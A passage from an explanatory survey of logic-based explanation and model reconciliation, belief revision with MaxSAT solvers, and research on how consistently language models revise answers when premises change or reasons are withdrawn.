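Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, suggest three measures for comparing explanations: the number of sentences, the number that are new to the user, and the number of simple sentences or their denials. The holiday explanation does better on all three. But accepting it means giving up one of her beliefs about the working day and one about the bus, while accepting the broken cable means giving up only one about the working day. The broken cable leaves her unaware of the holiday, though, so she may go on waiting for a bus. Their definition allows a measure to depend on the user's beliefs, so a program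 could also count the beliefs she gives up, but none of the three measures does this.

Vasileiou and colleagues say that, unlike belief revision, their framework does not have to preserve as many of the user's beliefs as possible. It doesn't have to remove every disagreement either. If block A is on block B in the program's knowledge base and the user believes the reverse, an explanation of something else may leave both beliefs unchanged.

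For planning problems, they choose what to retract by treating the program's base as correct and complete. Only one course of events is compatible with the program's plan, so any of the user's sentences that is false in that course of events is wrong, and the program's version replaces it. In the holiday case, a program whose base includes the sentence that today is not an ordinary working day would settle the tie by retracting d and keeping the opening hours.

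In a test of such explanations, participants planned a route between cities from incomplete instructions. Of those who then saw an explanation, 91% corrected their plan, compared with 24% of a control group that saw none. People can evidently use a missing fact once they have it. But the participants had only just received the instructions they were correcting, so the result is little evidence of whether an explanation can make someone give up a belief they have held for years.

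### Dialogue, and listeners whose beliefs are unknown

These methods assume that the program has a copy of the user's beliefs. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) replaces the copy with a conversation in which neither side can see the other's beliefs. The user can ask for reasons, the program can give them, and either can object. The conversation ends when the user has no questions or objections left.

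An example of this uses letters for the statements, but it can be read as a conversation about a cancelled picnic. The program argues that the picnic is cancelled because it is raining, the picnic is outdoors, and rain cancels outdoor picnics. The user objects that there is a tent, and that a picnic with a tent goes ahead. The program answers that there is no tent because the hire firm is closed. When the user asks why the firm is closed, the program says that today is a holiday and the firm closes on holidays. The user objects that the market is open in the rain, which never happens on a holiday. The program's knowledge base contains no answer to that, and the conversation ends.

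The user's base is then updated with the program's arguments, starting from the latest. If she had heard only the first argument, she could have restored consistency by giving up either her belief in the tent or the rule that a tent saves a picnic. The second argument shows that there is no tent, so she gives up that belief and keeps the rule. A conversation can thus give a reason to choose between two minimal removals.

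She must also give up the open market or her rule about it, although the program never answered that objection. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, meaning that the program's conclusion follows from the user's updated base. The proof depends on the update always accepting the program's premises. They defend this by treating her base as her picture of the program's base, so she can understand a decision without agreeing with it. Always accepting the program's premises would be a poor rule for what she herself should believe about the date.

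They also tested the method on artificial bases of up to 80,000 sentences, measuring how similar the user's base became to the program's. In one large test, similarity rose by 44.9% after a dialogue and 21.3% after a single explanation, though in a few tests the single explanation did better. The measure partly counts shared sentences, and a dialogue usually passes on more of them, so much of the dialogue's advantage was to be expected.

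More recent work has moved further from the assumption that the program knows what the listener believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home, since it would be cumbersome for a person to describe everything they believe. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) drops the assumption for reports written at the end of a shift, because the next worker may not have been chosen yet, has unknown prior knowledge, and cannot answer questions before the report must be written. Its system instead tries to get the state of the task right and records where each item came from. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) keeps model reconciliation and uses it to explain why a problem with continuously changing quantities has no solution.

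Correction can also run the other way. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, gives a formal account in which the user may correct the program's model or suggest actions for its plan. Rago and Martinez, in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, consider a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, together with a base of rules that describe its behaviour. When a user submits a rule that contradicts the base, the response depends on the setting:

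- While a developer is debugging the classifier, the new rule wins.
- While a group of experts is evaluating it, neither side has priority.
- After commercial release to many users, the existing rules win.

The success postulate is therefore appropriate only in the first setting. These revisions change the description but not the classifier, so the two can diverge. Rago and Martinez suggest using the distance between them as a sign that the classifier needs retraining.

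### How solvers find a retraction

Programs that have to retract sentences usually rely on a satisfiability solver, which either finds an assignment of true and false that makes every sentence in a set true or proves that none exists. In maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), the solver must make the "hard" sentences true and makes as many of the "soft" ones true as it can. If the neighbour's premises are hard and the agent's old beliefs are soft, the beliefs that the solver makes false form a removal set with the fewest possible beliefs. In the weighted version, each soft sentence has a positive weight, and the solver minimizes the total weight of the false ones.

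| Weights of d, d→o and d→p | Cost of giving up d | Cost of giving up both conditionals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | gives up d |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 4 | gives up d |
| 5, 2, 2 | 5 | 4 | gives up both conditionals |

In the second row, d has more weight than either conditional but is given up because the two together outweigh it. Under the priorities of Fagin and colleagues, a belief ranked above both conditionals would be kept, however many lower-ranked beliefs it conflicted with. Weights reproduce such a ranking only if each belief has more weight than all the beliefs below it combined.

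The weights can come from probabilities. Suppose that each of the three beliefs came from a separate source, that the sources err independently, and that the agent had no prior reason to favour any situation. The source for d is right 90% of the time, and the sources for the conditionals are each right 80% of the time. If today is a holiday on which everything is shut, either d is false and both conditionals are true, or d is true and both conditionals are false. The chance of getting these three reports is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 in the first case and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 in the second, so she should give up d. The solver reaches the same answer if a belief with reliability p has weight log(p/(1−p)), because adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

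Like Reiter's argument for small repairs, this calculation assumes that errors are independent. If both conditionals came from one sign in a shop window, they count as one report, the figures become 0.08 and 0.18, and she should give up the conditionals. Weights can also produce a tie, as with 4, 2 and 2, where both removals have a total weight of 4. A solver that returns a single answer then picks one arbitrarily.

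A program can avoid choosing which beliefs to remove by listing every inclusion-minimal removal, meaning every set of beliefs whose removal restores consistency when removing only part of the set would not. Reiter's search tree builds this list by finding conflicts, but a program can also build it using only repeated consistency tests. In the holiday case, the program could work as follows.

1. It goes through the old beliefs in order and keeps each one that is consistent with the premises and with those already kept. It keeps d and q, so the first removal set is {d→o, d→p}.
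2. It adds a requirement to keep at least one of those two conditionals, and starts again with them. This time it keeps both conditionals and q, so the second removal set is {d}.
3. It adds a requirement to keep d as well. No choice now meets both requirements, so the list is complete.

The list can be very long. If ten unrelated conflicts each involve two different old beliefs, there are 1,024 minimal removals.

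Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, use the link between conflicts and removals to decide what to tell the user. Suppose the program must explain its conclusion that Ann is in the office. Its knowledge base contains the statements that Ann or Ben is in, that Ben's car is outside whenever he is in, that his light is on whenever he is in, that his car is not outside, and that his light is off. The user knows only that Ben's car is not outside.

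The program first tests whether the user can already draw the conclusion. She can't, and the solver reports that an explanation must include the rule about the car or the rule about the light. The program tries the car rule, which is not enough, and the solver reports that the explanation must also include the sentence that Ann or Ben is there. These two sentences, together with the missing car, imply that Ann is in. The program always tries a smallest set of sentences that meets every requirement found so far, so the first set that works adds as little as possible.

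They can remove more of the user's old beliefs than the question requires. If the two bases conflict, the program first removes from the user's base a minimal set of sentences that contradict the program's base as a whole. A user who asks about the shop could therefore lose her belief about the colour of her bicycle because the program's base contradicts it.

The method was often much faster than the earlier search through models. On twelve planning problems with every precondition deleted from the user's model, it took 0.2 to 145 seconds, compared with 130 to 356 for the earlier search. When each action was missing several preconditions and effects, the new method finished all twelve problems, but the earlier search finished none within 25 minutes. The earlier search was faster on some problems with fewer differences between the models. Vasileiou and colleagues left it to later work to add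 weights that treat some sentences as harder to explain than others.

### Making a language model's answers consistent

Language models can give answers that contradict one another, and some researchers have treated these answers as a belief base to repair. In 2021, Nora Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, which stored a model's yes-or-no answers, and its confidence in each, outside the model. A weighted MaxSAT solver reversed answers that clashed with supplied rules, and the system added relevant stored answers to later questions. REFLEX, which some of the same researchers published in 2023, also left the model itself unchanged. It had the model generate the statements and rules that bear on each possible answer, then used a solver to remove contradictions among them.

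The weights came largely from the model's own confidence, so consistency did not guarantee truth. If a model is 90% confident that whales are fish and 70% confident that they are mammals, a solver that enforces "no fish is a mammal" rejects the true claim. He and colleagues (2026) continued this work with a method for repairing sets of claims in ordinary language. Others have tested whether models can revise their conclusions without a solver. Belief-R (2024), for example, tests whether a model correctly changes or keeps a conclusion when it receives new premises.

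### Withdrawing a reason

A conclusion can survive the loss of one reason if another supports it, as Doyle's nodes with several justifications did. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether language models handle this correctly. In its simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and the model chooses B. The next message withdraws B's priority and repeats the question. The model should still choose B if B also has the highest score, and otherwise switch to the candidate who does.

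Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in three sizes each, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. They also used the existing problem sets bAbI, which covers situations that change over time, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which cover logical inference. The table gives average accuracy after the withdrawal, first for direct answers and then for answers preceded by a brief reason.

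| Task | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7%, then 74.5% | 93.1%, then 91.8% |
| bAbI | 64.5%, then 79.8% | 56.4%, then 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 30.9%, then 53.5% | 81.3%, then 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 28.6%, then 41.2% | 42.3%, then 58.4% |

All ten models chose the right candidate before the withdrawal, so the drop to 46.7% comes from how they handled it. The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that excluded B and compared the other two candidates would always be right when the answer should change and always wrong when it should stay. Some of the written reasons contained this mistake. Direct answers on bAbI showed the opposite pattern, with lower accuracy when the answer should change. On ProofWriter the models were right only 52.7% of the time before the withdrawal, so the low scores there do not measure revision alone.

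When the answer should stay the same, telling five of the models to examine the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points in the candidate task, but by only 3.2 points on average across the four tasks. Training the models on examples of withdrawal helped much more, though mostly on problems like those in the training.

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, found a different fault in smaller models. DeltaLogic takes problems from FOLIO and ProofWriter, changes one premise, and asks the same question again. The change adds support for the conclusion, adds a fact that defeats it, removes its support, or adds something irrelevant. Dhanda tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Phi-4-mini-instruct, and asked each to answer "true", "false" or "uncertain".

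Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% of the problems correctly before they were changed and 47% afterward. Its answers were all correct when the change added support, and all wrong when the change removed support or added a defeating fact. In 60% of the cases where it had first been correct and the answer should have changed, it kept its old answer. Qwen3-4B did about as well. Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to every changed problem, so it never kept an old conclusion or drew a new one. Phi-4-mini-instruct's accuracy fell only from 95% to 85%.

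These models kept conclusions that had lost their support, whereas Park and colleagues' models often dropped conclusions that still had some. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Dhanda's models saw a corrected set of premises, while the other models read a message withdrawing one, and the candidate task always had another candidate to switch to. Dhanda also used only 30 problems for each of the two smallest models and 20 for each of the others, so a single answer changes a model's accuracy by three to five percentage points.
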